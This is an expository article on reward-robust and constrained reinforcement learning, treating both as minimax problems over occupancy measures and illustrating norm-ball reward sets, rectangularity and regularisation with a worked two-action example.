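# Reward-robust and constrained reinforcement learning as worst cases over a set of objectives

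## Background: policies as visit frequencies and objectives as functions of them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The standard theory assumes that the designer has specified the right reward and only wants to maximize it. Reward-robust RL relaxes the first assumption by looking for behaviour that does well under every reward function in a set of candidates, including the least favourable. Constrained RL relaxes the second by keeping a single reward but adding limits on other quantities, such as energy use or the rate of unsafe events, which the agent must respect on average.

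*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents reward-robust and constrained reinforcement learning as special cases of one problem, in which the agent chooses its behaviour and an adversary then picks the worst objective from a set. The connection is easier to see if we describe behaviour by how often each combination of situation and action occurs, rather than, as is usual, by what the agent does in each situation. Many objectives that look awkward in the usual description are simple when written in terms of these frequencies.

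### The decision process and its visit frequencies

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition rule p(s′|s,a) for the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution ρ for the starting state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, and a policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s. A reward at step t is weighted by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. Such a policy uses only the current state, but Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that policies with access to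 the whole history do no better when the goal is expected reward.

The occupancy measure of a policy is

λ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where t runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits the pair (s,a). The factor (1−γ) makes the entries sum to one, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). There is a concrete way to read the formula. Suppose that after every step the process stops with probability 1−γ. Then λ(s,a) is the chance that (s,a) is the last pair before it stops. Some authors, Belomestny and colleagues among them, leave the factor out, and their formulas then differ from the ones here by a constant.

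Expected reward takes a very simple form in these terms. Exchanging the order of the sums gives

(1−γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ)] = Σ_(s,a) R(s,a) λ(s,a) = ⟨R,λ⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove the identity for discounted rewards and also for long-run averages. One consequence is important once the reward itself is in doubt. Two policies with the same λ earn the same under every reward function, so λ holds everything about a policy that any expected reward could depend on.

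A simple example has one state and two actions. Action a has reward 1 and cost 1, and action b has reward 0.4 and cost 0. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of choosing a. This probability is the same at every step, so the visit frequencies are λ = (p, 1−p) for any discount factor. The expected reward is p + 0.4(1−p) = 0.4 + 0.6p and the expected cost is p, so raising p by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the reward and 0.1 to the cost. Without a constraint, and with full trust in the reward, the best choice is p = 1, which has expected reward 1 and expected cost 1.

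### Which frequencies are possible

Not every distribution over state-action pairs belongs to some policy. An agent cannot spend half its time in a room that it has no way of entering. The exact condition is a balance of flows, one equation for each state s:

Σ_a λ(s,a) = (1−γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ_(s′,a′) p(s|s′,a′) λ(s′,a′).

The left side is the total weight on s. The first term on the right counts the runs that start in s, and the second counts arrivals from the previous step, discounted once. Separating the t = 0 term from the rest in the definition of λ gives this equation. Adding the equations over all states gives T = (1−γ) + γT for the total weight T, so T = 1 automatically. The equations and the requirement that no entry is negative are finitely many linear conditions, and the set they define is bounded, so it is a convex polytope. It has flat sides and contains the straight segment between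 any two of its points. In the two-action example, the polytope is the segment from (0,1) to (1,0).

Every point of the occupancy polytope comes from a policy, which one recovers by

π(a|s) = λ(s,a) / Σ_a′ λ(s,a′).

In state s, the policy picks action a with probability equal to the share of visits to s in which a occurs. If the agent never visits s, the denominator is zero and any choice will do; Zahavy and colleagues pick uniformly at random. The recovered policy has the original λ because, for a fixed policy, the flow equations have exactly one solution, a lemma that Liu and colleagues use. Belomestny and colleagues add that the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures is one-to-one on the states that the agent can reach.

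Ordinary RL is therefore a linear program that maximises the linear function ⟨R,λ⟩ over a polytope. A linear function always has a maximum at a corner of the polytope, which fits the fact that every reward function has an optimal deterministic policy. Limits on expected cost are also linear in λ, so *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the constrained problem as a linear program over the same measures, where the limits remove part of the polytope.

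### Convex in the frequencies, usually not in the policy

A function is convex if its graph between any two points never lies above the straight line joining them, and concave if it never lies below that line. Convexity helps in minimisation because every local minimum of a convex function is global. Linear functions are both convex and concave, so the standard problem, which is linear in λ, is particularly easy to optimise.

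Learning algorithms, however, usually store parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, rather than λ. These parameters determine a policy, which determines the occupancy measure λ_θ. Either step can destroy convexity. In the two-action example, a common parameterisation is p = 1/(1+e^(−θ)). The reward 0.4 + 0.6p is linear in p but S-shaped in θ. It is convex for negative θ and concave for positive θ, and it approaches its maximum, at p = 1, only as θ goes to infinity.

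Listing the action probabilities directly fixes this when there is one state, but not when there are several, because the probabilities multiply along a path. Suppose the agent moves from a start state to a second state with probability x and otherwise goes to a dead end. In the second state it takes a rewarded action with probability y, and the run then enters the dead end as well. The rewarded state-action pair has occupancy (1−γ)γxy. The policies (x,y) = (1,1) and (0,0) have xy equal to 1 and 0, which average ½, but the policy halfway between them has xy = ¼, so the product is not concave. The policies (1,0) and (0,1) both have xy = 0, but their midpoint also has xy = ¼, so the product is not convex either.

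Averaging the occupancy measures instead gives the right answer. The average of the measures of (1,1) and (0,0) corresponds to tossing a fair coin at the start and following the chosen policy throughout. The recovery formula turns this average into the policy x = ½, y = 1, for which xy = ½. Here y = 1 because only (1,1) reaches the second state.

Belomestny and colleagues use the term "hidden convexity" for problems like this, which become convex after an invertible but nonlinear change of variable. However, *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) points out that one controls λ only implicitly, by changing the policy. In a small MDP with known transitions, one can optimise over λ directly, but in other settings practical methods mostly follow gradients in θ.

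*On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (2021) limits its claim that the occupancies form a polytope to parameterisations that can represent any policy. If a parameterisation in the example above forces x = y, the occupancies of the move and of the rewarded action are proportional to x and x². These trace a curve that does not contain the line segment between two of its points, so the set of occupancies is not convex.

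### Objectives that are not rewards

An objective written as a function of λ need not be linear. A general utility is any function f that scores an occupancy measure. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, study concave utilities that the policy maximises. Liu and colleagues use the opposite sign, treating f as a cost that the policy minimises. The rest of the discussion follows their convention, under which ordinary expected reward becomes f(λ) = −⟨R,λ⟩.

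Exploration is a standard nonlinear case. The agent has no reward to pursue, so it tries to visit all states as evenly as possible. Zhang and colleagues measure this evenness by the entropy −Σ_s λ(s) log λ(s), where λ(s) is the total weight on state s. Entropy is concave and largest when all states get equal weight, so the agent minimises negative entropy. With a suitable offset for each reward function, negative entropy is itself a worst case over reward functions. In imitation, another nonlinear case, the designer has a record of how often a demonstrator visits each state. The agent minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its own visit frequencies to the demonstrator's. This measure of mismatch is convex and is zero only if the frequencies match.

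Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some convex objectives, no fixed reward function has the same set of optimal policies. The two-action example shows this. The entropy of the pair (p, 1−p) has its single maximum at p = ½, but for any fixed reward on the two actions, the expected reward is a straight line in p. If the line slopes, the optimum is at p = 0 or p = 1, and if it is flat, every p is optimal, so no reward makes p = ½ the only optimum.

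Most RL algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. This requires rewards that add up from step to step, and more general objectives don't always have this form. Under an entropy objective, for example, how much one more visit to a state contributes depends on how often the policy goes there in total. Zhang and colleagues observe that the value function is not well defined for general utilities, so they search over policies directly.

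*Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Utility* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) added robustness to this framework by protecting the policy against changes in the environment. Liu and colleagues later held the environment fixed and let the utility vary.

### When the order of moves does not matter

When the utility can vary, the agent picks λ to minimize a cost f_ξ(λ), and an adversary picks the parameter ξ, which labels a utility, to maximize it. Whoever moves second sees the other's choice, so the cost when the agent moves first, min_λ max_ξ f_ξ(λ), is at least the cost when the adversary moves first, max_ξ min_λ f_ξ(λ). A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two are equal.

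Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, restates von Neumann's original minimax theorem for a function that is linear in each player's choice when both players choose from simplices. In game theory, these are the sets of probability distributions over a finite list of moves. The more general version relevant here requires only that both sets be nonempty, convex and compact (closed and bounded), and that the function be continuous, convex in the minimiser's variable and concave in the maximiser's. *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* (2024) derives the minimax equality under these conditions. The equality means that neither player gains from seeing the other's move first.

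The two-action example shows why convexity of the set matters. Suppose that, in place of the example's rewards and costs, an adversary chooses a number q between 0 and 1, and the agent loses q for action a and 1−q for action b. The agent's expected loss is pq + (1−p)(1−q). Suppose first that the agent may only use p = 0 or p = 1. If the agent commits first, the adversary puts the full loss on the chosen action and the agent loses 1. If the adversary commits first, the agent takes the action with the smaller loss, so the adversary's best choice is q = ½ and the agent loses ½. Now allow every p between 0 and 1. The agent can commit to p = ½ and lose ½ whatever q is, so the order no longer matters.

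Even when the two values are equal, finding the worst objective and then optimising against it does not, in general, produce the robust policy. Against q = ½, every policy has cost ½, including p = 1, but the cost of p = 1 rises to 1 if the adversary switches to q = 1. Only p = ½ guarantees a cost of at most ½ for every q.

For RL, the theorem applies to λ, not directly to θ. Liu and colleagues point out that with a finite MDP and a known model, the robust problem is convex-concave in (λ, ξ) if f is convex in λ and concave in ξ. The occupancy polytope is convex and compact, so the only remaining condition is that the adversary's set is too. (Some proofs, such as the one in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (2025), also require sets with nonempty interiors. The polytope has an empty interior in the full space because the entries of λ sum to one, but describing it with fewer coordinates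 removes the difficulty, just as p can replace the pair (p, 1−p).) The equality then carries over to θ if the parameterisation can reach every policy, since minimising over θ then covers the same frequencies as minimising over λ. With a more limited policy class, the equality may fail, as it did for the agent that could not randomise.

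## What it means to put an uncertainty set on the objective

Write f_ξ for the utility with label ξ, and Ξ for the set of labels open to the adversary. The problem that Liu and colleagues pose is then

min_θ max_(ξ∈Ξ) f_ξ(λ_θ).

The robust envelope, Γ(θ) = max_(ξ∈Ξ) f_ξ(λ_θ), is a policy's objective value after the adversary chooses ξ to maximize it. The agent chooses the policy that minimizes Γ.

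The designer separately chooses the family, which is the rule that turns a label ξ into a utility f_ξ, and the set Ξ of possible labels. The same interval of numbers can describe two unrelated problems under different families. In the two-action example, ξ could be the unknown reward of action a, so that f_ξ(λ) = −(ξp + 0.4(1−p)), or a weight on the cost of a, so that f_ξ(λ) = −(0.4 + 0.6p) + ξ(p − τ), where τ is a limit on expected cost. For Ξ, Liu and colleagues suggest a ball of all labels within a distance d₀ of an estimate ξ̂, and they require the set to be convex and compact.

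When d₀ = 0, the ball contains only ξ̂, so the adversary has nothing to choose and the problem becomes min_θ f_ξ̂(λ_θ), which is RL with one fixed utility.

Γ depends only on which utilities the adversary can choose from, so relabelling them changes neither Γ nor the robust policy. But relabelling can break the concavity in ξ that the minimax theorem requires. The utility is linear in ξ when ξ is the reward of a, but when ξ is the square of that reward, the utility contains the term −√ξ·p, which is convex in ξ.

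When f is linear in ξ, adding the values between members of the set doesn't change the envelope, because a linear function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. The set {0.2, 1.8} of rewards for a therefore gives the same envelope as the whole interval from 0.2 to 1.8. When f is nonlinear in ξ, a label between two others can be worse than both.

### Three readings of the set

The algebra is the same whatever the reason for having more than one objective, but the value of the solution depends on the reason.

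The most familiar reason to put an uncertainty set on the objective is that the designer does not know which member of the set is the true objective. Reward-robust RL uses this reading, and Liu and colleagues attribute the ignorance to human bias, modelling errors and shifts between training and deployment. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) gives a more literal case, in which a robot must cross a mapped building while an opponent watches through hidden sensors. Each possible sensor placement gives a cost vector that counts how many sensors see each location. One of these vectors is the real one, but the robot cannot find out which.

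The same paper has an example with no ignorance in it. Three judges rate a welding robot, one for speed, one for power consumption and one for precision, and each judge can eliminate it. The designer knows all three objectives and all three count, so the sensible policy maximises the lowest score. As McMahan and colleagues note, this policy is also optimal if an adversary picks a distribution from which a single judge is then drawn. The two situations share a solution, but the grounds for membership differ. A fourth judge enters the set because somebody has a right to a veto, however sure the designer is about everything else. (The scores are expectations, so a robot that tosses a coin between a fast program and a precise one may satisfy every judge on average and still fail one of them on the day.)

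Neither reading fits constrained RL. Each label is a vector of non-negative weights, one per limit, and the corresponding utility adds to the main cost the weighted amount by which the policy exceeds the limits. The designer knows the reward, the costs and the limits, and the weights don't express beliefs about how much reward should offset a unit of unsafe behaviour. Maximising over the weights is a computational device for penalising violations, and no member of the set is anyone's objective. The same is true when negative entropy is written as a worst case over reward functions, since the designer wants even coverage of the states and is not uncertain about any reward.

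One way to tell the readings apart is by what happens when the set grows. If the set describes ignorance, a larger set protects against more errors but usually lowers performance. If it lists interested parties, a larger set means the policy must account for another party's objective. If it is a range of constraint weights, enlarging it beyond a certain size does not change the optimal policy.

Constrained RL can also be written as a worst case over a set of objectives, but the resulting policy is not robust to errors in the reward or the costs, because the set does not include such errors.

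### Worst case and average

A designer with several candidate objectives could also average them, minimising Σ_ξ w_ξ f_ξ(λ) with weights w_ξ that sum to one. This sum is itself a utility, so averaging is a problem whose uncertainty set has a single point. When the candidates are reward functions, averaging is the same as using the mean reward function, so the policy does not depend on how much the candidates disagree.

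Suppose that in the two-action example the reward of a is either 0.2 or 1.8, with equal chance, while b still has reward 0.4. The mean reward of a is 1, so the average is 0.4 + 0.6p and the averaging agent picks a. For the worst case, the reward of a is 0.2, the expected reward is 0.2p + 0.4(1−p) = 0.4 − 0.2p, and the best choice is p = 0. The worst-case agent picks b. It gives up 0.6 on average to avoid a possible shortfall of 0.2. (Minimax regret, which compares each policy with the best one for the same reward, would mix the two actions.)

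The two rules are closer than the example suggests. The largest of several numbers equals their largest weighted average, because all the weight can go on the largest number. A worst case over objectives is therefore an average under the least favourable weights. When it does not matter whether the policy or the weights are chosen first, the robust policy is also optimal under those weights, though often not uniquely. In the example, all the weight is on 0.2.

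McMahan and colleagues computed such weights for a robot playing laser tag in a university building, where a sensor could stand in one of four places and face one of eight directions. Four of these placements had weights of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11, and the robot's best plan was to choose at random among several routes. The weights are computed from the game alone, without evidence of what the opponent has done, even though they look like beliefs about the opponent.

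### The argument for the worst case, and what it assumes

The argument applies when the set is read as describing ignorance, and it assumes that the true objective is in Ξ. It then follows by arithmetic that the true cost of any policy is at most Γ(θ), and the robust policy has the lowest such bound. If the true objective lies outside Ξ, the bound may fail badly. In the example, the robust choice b looks safe because the set varies only the reward of a. If the designer were wrong about b and its reward were −1, the policy would earn −1.

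The worst-case approach also assumes that the agent must commit before it learns anything about the objective. McMahan and colleagues state this assumption openly and warn that their algorithms produce suboptimal policies where it fails, as when a robot can notice sensors and so could check a path before following it. To see how much this can matter in the example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose that the agent can try a once, see its reward, and then settle on the better action. It earns 0.1·0.2 + 0.9·0.4 = 0.38 if the reward of a is low and 1.8 if it is high. The average is 1.09, which is better than always choosing a. The worst case is only 0.02 below that of always choosing b, but a strict worst-case agent would still choose b every time because of that difference.

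The argument also requires the numbers from different utilities to be comparable. Adding a constant never changes the best policy when there is only one utility, but adding a constant to one utility in a set can change which policy is best in the worst case. Suppose we add 2 to both rewards in the case where a has reward 0.2 and b has 0.4. Within that case, b is still better by the same margin. But the other case, with rewards 1.8 for a and 0.4 for b, is now the worse one for every policy, so the worst-case agent switches from b to a. Added constants don't change which policy has the best average, but the designer's choice of scale for each utility can. A reward in euros has a natural zero and unit, whereas a reward inferred from somebody's preferences has neither until the designer fixes them.

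The worst-case rule rests on two disputed assumptions, that the designer has no probabilities over Ξ worth using and that a guaranteed level matters more than gains above it. The usual objection is that the rule ignores probabilities even when they are available, so one unlikely member of the set can determine the choice. In the example, the agent would choose b even if the chance of the high reward were 99%.

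An uncertainty set can include partial knowledge of probabilities. Suppose each objective in the set is labelled by w, the probability of the low reward. The mean reward of action a is then 0.2w + 1.8(1−w) = 1.8 − 1.6w. If the designer knows that w = ½, the set has one point and the agent averages. If the designer knows only that w lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the worst mean is 0.84, and the agent still picks a. The agent switches to b only if the set includes values of w above 0.875. Averaging and the plain worst case are therefore two ends of a scale, and the position on it depends on how much the designer knows.

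This is a good reply, but a designer who knows that the chances are equal cannot appeal to ignorance to justify choosing b, and would have to argue instead that a reward of 0.2 is intolerable. Someone must also decide which values of w are admissible, which is a cruder judgement about probability.

None of this applies to constrained RL, where it makes no sense to ask how probable a weight is. For the three judges, the corresponding dispute is whether a large gain for one party can fairly make up for a small loss to another.

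### From sets of utilities to sets of reward functions

Decision theorists studied the worst case over utilities before it was used in RL. In decision theory, a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the standard theory ranks lotteries by the expectation of one utility function u. *Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni, 2002) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a person's preferences to match a set of utility functions instead, so that the person ranks each lottery by its lowest expected utility over the set. Maccheroni interprets this person as a conservative decision maker who is unclear about how good the outcomes are and acts as if taking the worst of many evaluations. The set summarises the person's choices, so none of its utility functions has to be the true one.

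The formula for a lottery's lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions carries over to RL almost unchanged. An occupancy measure λ is a lottery over state-action pairs, and a reward function R takes the place of the utility function. The lowest expected utility is then min_R ⟨R,λ⟩, which reward-robust RL maximises. However, an agent can choose only the lotteries in the occupancy polytope.

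McMahan and colleagues reached the same form a year later, starting from planning. For a finite set of cost vectors c₁, …, c_k, they minimise a number z subject to the flow equations and to ⟨c_j,λ⟩ ≤ z for every j. This is still a linear program, with one extra variable and k extra conditions, so in a small known environment the worst-case problem is only slightly harder to solve than the ordinary one. On the robot problem, their methods that alternate between finding a good policy and finding a bad cost vector were at least ten times as fast as solving the linear program directly.

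Operations research supplied a way to build the set. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage (2015; working draft 2011) consider all utility functions that fit what a person has revealed, such as a preference for some lotteries over others or an aversion to risk. If the person prefers lottery A to lottery B, the expected utility of A must be at least that of B. This is a linear inequality in the utility function, so these preferences define a convex set that shrinks as they accumulate. In *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trace this approach back to Maccheroni and extend it to outcomes with several attributes.

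The two-action example shows a limit of the method. If the reward for a is initially between 0.2 and 1.8, and the person says that a is at least as good as b, only rewards from 0.4 to 1.8 remain. The worst-case reward is then 0.4 for every p, so the rule treats a and b as equally good, although a is better under every remaining reward except 0.4 itself. Choosing a requires another criterion to break the tie, such as the average reward.

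Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra (2012), in *Robust Decision Making using a General Utility Set*, drop the assumptions about the person's attitude to risk and require only that utility increases with the outcome. They also study the effect of enlarging the set, moving from a smaller set to a larger one that contains it by blending their members in proportions 1−κ and κ. They prove that the loss in the best guaranteed value increases with κ and is concave, so each equal increase in κ adds no more loss than the one before. For a fixed decision, the worst-case value is linear in κ. The loss under the best decision is therefore the minimum of many linear functions, which is concave.

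In the example, if the small set contains only the reward 1 for a and the large set runs from 0.2 to 1.8, the blended set runs from 1 − 0.8κ to 1 + 0.8κ. The guaranteed reward falls from 1 to 0.4 as κ rises from 0 to 0.75. At that point the agent switches to b, so more ambiguity about a no longer lowers the guaranteed reward.

These utilities of money cannot always be written as utilities of an occupancy measure. Suppose one agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between a and b, and another tosses it once and keeps to the result. Both have λ = (½, ½). With the original rewards and γ close to 1, the first earns close to 0.7 in nearly every run, while the second earns either 1 or 0.4. A risk-averse person prefers the first, but any function of λ gives both the same value. Sets of utilities over total reward therefore do not fit the common form unless the designer adds the running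 total to the state. *Preference ambiguity and robustness in multistage decision making* (2025) studies decisions in several stages, with an uncertain utility at each stage that may depend on the history.

The two most recent steps differ in what the adversary controls. In Chen and colleagues' work, ξ denotes the transition rule. The problem is min_θ max_ξ f(λ_(θ,ξ)), and the adversary changes how often the agent reaches each state. In Liu and colleagues' work, ξ denotes the utility, and the adversary changes only how those frequencies are scored. The two-action example has a single state, so uncertain transitions would have no effect on it, while an uncertain reward changes the best action.

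The adversary's problem is also harder in the earlier paper. The occupancy measure depends on the transition rule in a complicated way, so f(λ_(θ,ξ)) is generally not concave in ξ even when f is linear. In the reward-robust and constrained cases of Liu and colleagues, the utility is linear in ξ. Limits on cost also enter the two frameworks differently. Chen and colleagues set f to infinity for any occupancy measure that breaks a limit, which also covers limits that must hold under every transition rule in the set. Liu and colleagues represent the limits through the adversary's weights.

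## Reward-robust RL: the set contains candidate reward functions

Reward-robust RL fits the common problem with very little work, because a reward function can serve as its own label. Let Ξ be the set ℛ of candidate reward functions, and let f_ξ(λ) = −⟨ξ,λ⟩, which is expected reward written as a cost. Then

min_θ max_(ξ∈Ξ) f_ξ(λ_θ) = min_θ max_(R∈ℛ) −⟨R,λ_θ⟩ = −max_θ min_(R∈ℛ) ⟨R,λ_θ⟩.

The second equality holds because the largest value of −x is minus the smallest value of x, and, for the agent's choice, the smallest value of −x is minus the largest value of x. Apart from the sign in front, the right side is the reward-robust RL problem, with the expected reward ⟨R,λ⟩ as the policy's return. This is Proposition 1 of Liu and colleagues. Their printed proof drops the minus sign and so equates two numbers that are negatives of each other, but the optimal policies are the same.

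The proposition requires ℛ to be nonempty, convex and compact. Compactness ensures that a worst reward function exists. The calculation above doesn't use convexity, which matters only for swapping the order of moves.

For a fixed set, the worst-case return is the minimum of linear functions of λ, so it is concave in λ. A concave function on a polytope can have its maximum away from the corners. A reward-robust agent may therefore have to randomise, whereas a single reward function always has an optimal deterministic policy.

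### A norm ball becomes a penalty on concentrated visits

Designers usually take ℛ to be a ball of radius d around a nominal reward R̂. If u = R − R̂ is the error in the nominal reward, the ball contains every R with ‖u‖_k ≤ d, where ‖u‖_k = (Σ|u(s,a)|^k)^(1/k) and k ≥ 1. This norm is the Euclidean distance between R and R̂ for k = 2, the total absolute error for k = 1, and the largest single absolute error as k goes to infinity.

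The adversary wants to make ⟨R̂,λ⟩ + ⟨u,λ⟩ small and controls only the second term. Hölder's inequality bounds the size of that term by ‖u‖_k‖λ‖_q, where the dual exponent q satisfies 1/k + 1/q = 1. So no error in the ball can cost the agent more than d‖λ‖_q. The error

u(s,a) = −d (λ(s,a)/‖λ‖_q)^(q−1)

costs exactly this much, and it has norm d because (q−1)k = q. The worst-case return is therefore

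min_R ⟨R,λ⟩ = ⟨R̂,λ⟩ − d‖λ‖_q.

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove this formula in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*. They leave the factor 1−γ out of the occupancy measure, which rescales both terms equally. Liu and colleagues use the same closed form for general utilities, after replacing f with its linear approximation at the centre of the ball. The closed form is approximate in general but exact when f is linear in ξ, as it is here.

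The adversary lowers rewards most where the agent goes most often, so the penalty is large for a policy that concentrates its visits. With k = 2, the norm ‖λ‖₂ is 1 if the policy always visits the same pair and 0.1 if it spreads its visits evenly over 100 pairs. Spreading visits helps for the same reason as diversifying a portfolio, since an error in the reward for any one pair then affects only a small part of the return. As d grows, the penalty outweighs the nominal reward, and the agent eventually spreads its visits as evenly as the dynamics allow, regardless of what the nominal reward is.

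The penalty depends strongly on the exponent k. For k = ∞, the dual exponent is 1. Since ‖λ‖₁ = 1 for every policy, the penalty is the constant d, which lowers the guarantee but does not change the best policy. For k = 1, the penalty is d times the largest entry of λ, because the adversary puts its whole budget on the most visited pair.

### The two-action example

The nominal reward in the example is (1, 0.4), and the nominal return is 0.4 + 0.6p. With only a's reward uncertain, between 0.2 and 1.8, the worst-case agent picked b, which guarantees 0.4. Now let the candidates form a Euclidean ball of radius d, so that b's reward is uncertain too. The agent maximises

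0.4 + 0.6p − d√(p² + (1−p)²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6 = d(2p−1)/√(p² + (1−p)²). At p = 1 the right side equals d, so if d is at most 0.6, the worst-case return is still rising when p reaches 1, and the agent always chooses a. For d = 1 the solution is p ≈ 0.73, with a worst-case return of about 0.06, compared with 0 for always choosing a and −0.6 for always choosing b.

At p ≈ 0.73, the worst reward function lowers a's reward by 0.94 and b's by 0.34, which leaves both at 0.06. Every policy earns 0.06 under this reward function, so the agent could not do better even if it knew the adversary's choice, which confirms the solution.

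Four sets with the same centre and d = 1 give four different policies:

| Candidate reward functions | Worst-case return | Best p | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| a's reward is off by at most d, b's is known | 0.4 + 0.6p − dp | 0 | 0.4 |
| each reward is off by at most d (k = ∞) | 0.4 + 0.6p − d | 1 | 0 |
| Euclidean ball (k = 2) | 0.4 + 0.6p − d√(p² + (1−p)²) | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| the errors add up to at most d (k = 1) | 0.4 + 0.6p − d·max(p, 1−p) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

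For d below 0.6, all four sets recommend p = 1 and guarantee 1 − d. Above 0.6, the recommendation depends on which errors the designer allows to occur together. Comparing the guarantees doesn't show which row is best, because each guarantee holds only for its own set, and a higher one is easier to get with a smaller set. A designer who writes "a ball of radius 1" without a reason for the norm is in effect choosing the policy arbitrarily.

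### Rectangular and coupled sets

In a problem with many states, the designer must also decide whether errors in different states are related. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary picks the reward of each state-action pair independently from its own range. It is s-rectangular if the adversary picks independently in each state but faces a joint limit on the rewards of the actions within a state. In a coupled set, a choice in one state can restrict the choices in others. A norm ball over the whole reward function is coupled unless k = ∞.

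Independence makes the problem easier because the worst case then splits up by state. For an s-rectangular set, the worst-case value of a policy π satisfies a version of the Bellman equation,

v(s) = min_(R_s∈ℛ_s) Σ_a π(a|s) [R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)],

where ℛ_s is the set of possible rewards in state s. One can solve each small minimisation separately, and the local worst cases always fit together into a single member of ℛ. In a coupled set they may not. Suppose that every policy divides its visits evenly between two states, each with one action and a nominal reward of 1, and that at most one of the two rewards is really 0. The true worst-case return is ½. The Bellman equation above sets the reward to 0 in both states and gives 0.

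Gadot and colleagues prove that, in general, the recursion on a coupled set converges to the robust value for the smallest s-rectangular set containing the coupled set. This value is a valid lower bound, but it can be much too low. For a ball of radius d, the smallest such set allows an error of size d in every state at once, and the penalty grows from d‖λ‖_q to d Σ_s ‖λ(s,·)‖_q, where λ(s,·) lists the visits to the pairs in state s. If a deterministic policy visits 100 states equally often and k = 2, the penalty is d instead of d/10.

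Rectangularity also affects what kind of policy is optimal. Under an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary sets every reward to the bottom of its range, whatever the agent does. The problem is then ordinary RL with lower rewards, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Under an s-rectangular ball, the agent can benefit from randomising among the actions in each state. Under a coupled ball, it can also benefit from spreading its visits over states.

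When the dynamics are uncertain, general coupled sets make the robust problem NP-hard, so researchers often treat rectangularity as necessary for a solvable problem. With uncertain rewards it is unnecessary, at least in a small known environment. The robust return is concave in λ for any convex ℛ, and for a finite list of candidates the problem is the linear program of McMahan and colleagues, which doesn't require rectangularity. Gadot and colleagues add that the agent gains nothing by remembering its history, because every history-dependent policy has the same visit frequencies as some policy that uses only the current state. The benefit of rectangularity here is that it allows Bellman recursions and the learning algorithms that rely on them.

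### Policy regularisation as reward robustness

Many RL algorithms use policy regularisation, which adds a term to the objective that depends on the action probabilities, usually to keep the policy random enough to explore or to stop it from changing too fast. Policy regularisation also tends to make the learned behaviour less sensitive to disturbances. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, explain this effect by showing that optimising for the worst-case reward function in an s-rectangular set is a form of regularisation.

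Suppose the rewards in state s lie in a Euclidean ball of radius α_s around their nominal values. Applying the norm-ball calculation in each state turns the robust Bellman equation into

v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [R̂(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)] − α_s‖π(·|s)‖₂.

The result is the ordinary equation with a penalty for committing to one action in place of the minimisation. For other norms, the dual norm replaces ‖·‖₂, with a proof in the appendix. For other shapes of ℛ_s, the penalty is the largest amount by which an error in the set can lower the expected reward in s. An agent can also learn such a policy from experience under the nominal model, without sampling rewards from the set.

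Derman and colleagues also start from regularisers already in use and derive the reward sets behind them. For Shannon entropy, their set allows the error u(s,a) to take any value from ln(1/π(a|s)) upwards. The worst case is the lower end, and averaging it over the policy's actions gives the entropy bonus. The algebra is right, but interpreting it as robustness is a strain. The set depends on the policy, so it isn't the fixed Ξ that Proposition 1 requires, and since ln(1/π(a|s)) is never negative, every reward in the set is at least as high as the nominal one. In the two-action example with p = ½, the candidate rewards start at 1.69 for a and 1.09 for b, so the set excludes the nominal (1, 0.4). Entropy regularisation may well protect against a reward that is lower than expected, but this set isn't evidence that it does.

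The regularised equation saves computing time in practice. It was tested on a 5×5 grid in which an agent starts at a random position and can end the episode in a cell worth 1 or a cell worth 10. Both the rewards and the transitions were uncertain, with (s,a)-rectangular sets. Evaluating one fixed policy took 0.008 seconds without robustness, 0.02 seconds with the regularised equation, and 54.8 seconds with a robust method that solves a minimisation at every step. Finding a good policy took 0.03 seconds with the regularised equation and 118.6 seconds with the robust method. The regularised and robust evaluations gave the same values, as expected from the theory. However, these timings are for the harder problem with uncertain transitions. If only the rewards vary in an (s,a)-rectangular set, the minimisation is just a subtraction and needs no slow solver.

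### Learning with a coupled ball

For a coupled ball, the penalty depends on the visit frequencies, which the action probabilities determine only indirectly. To evaluate a fixed policy, Gadot and colleagues compute its occupancy measure, lower each reward by the worst-case error, and then evaluate as usual. Improving the policy is harder. The standard step switches to the best action in each state under the current worst reward function, but this changes the visit frequencies and therefore the worst reward function. Gadot and colleagues instead move the policy gradually along the gradient of the robust return.

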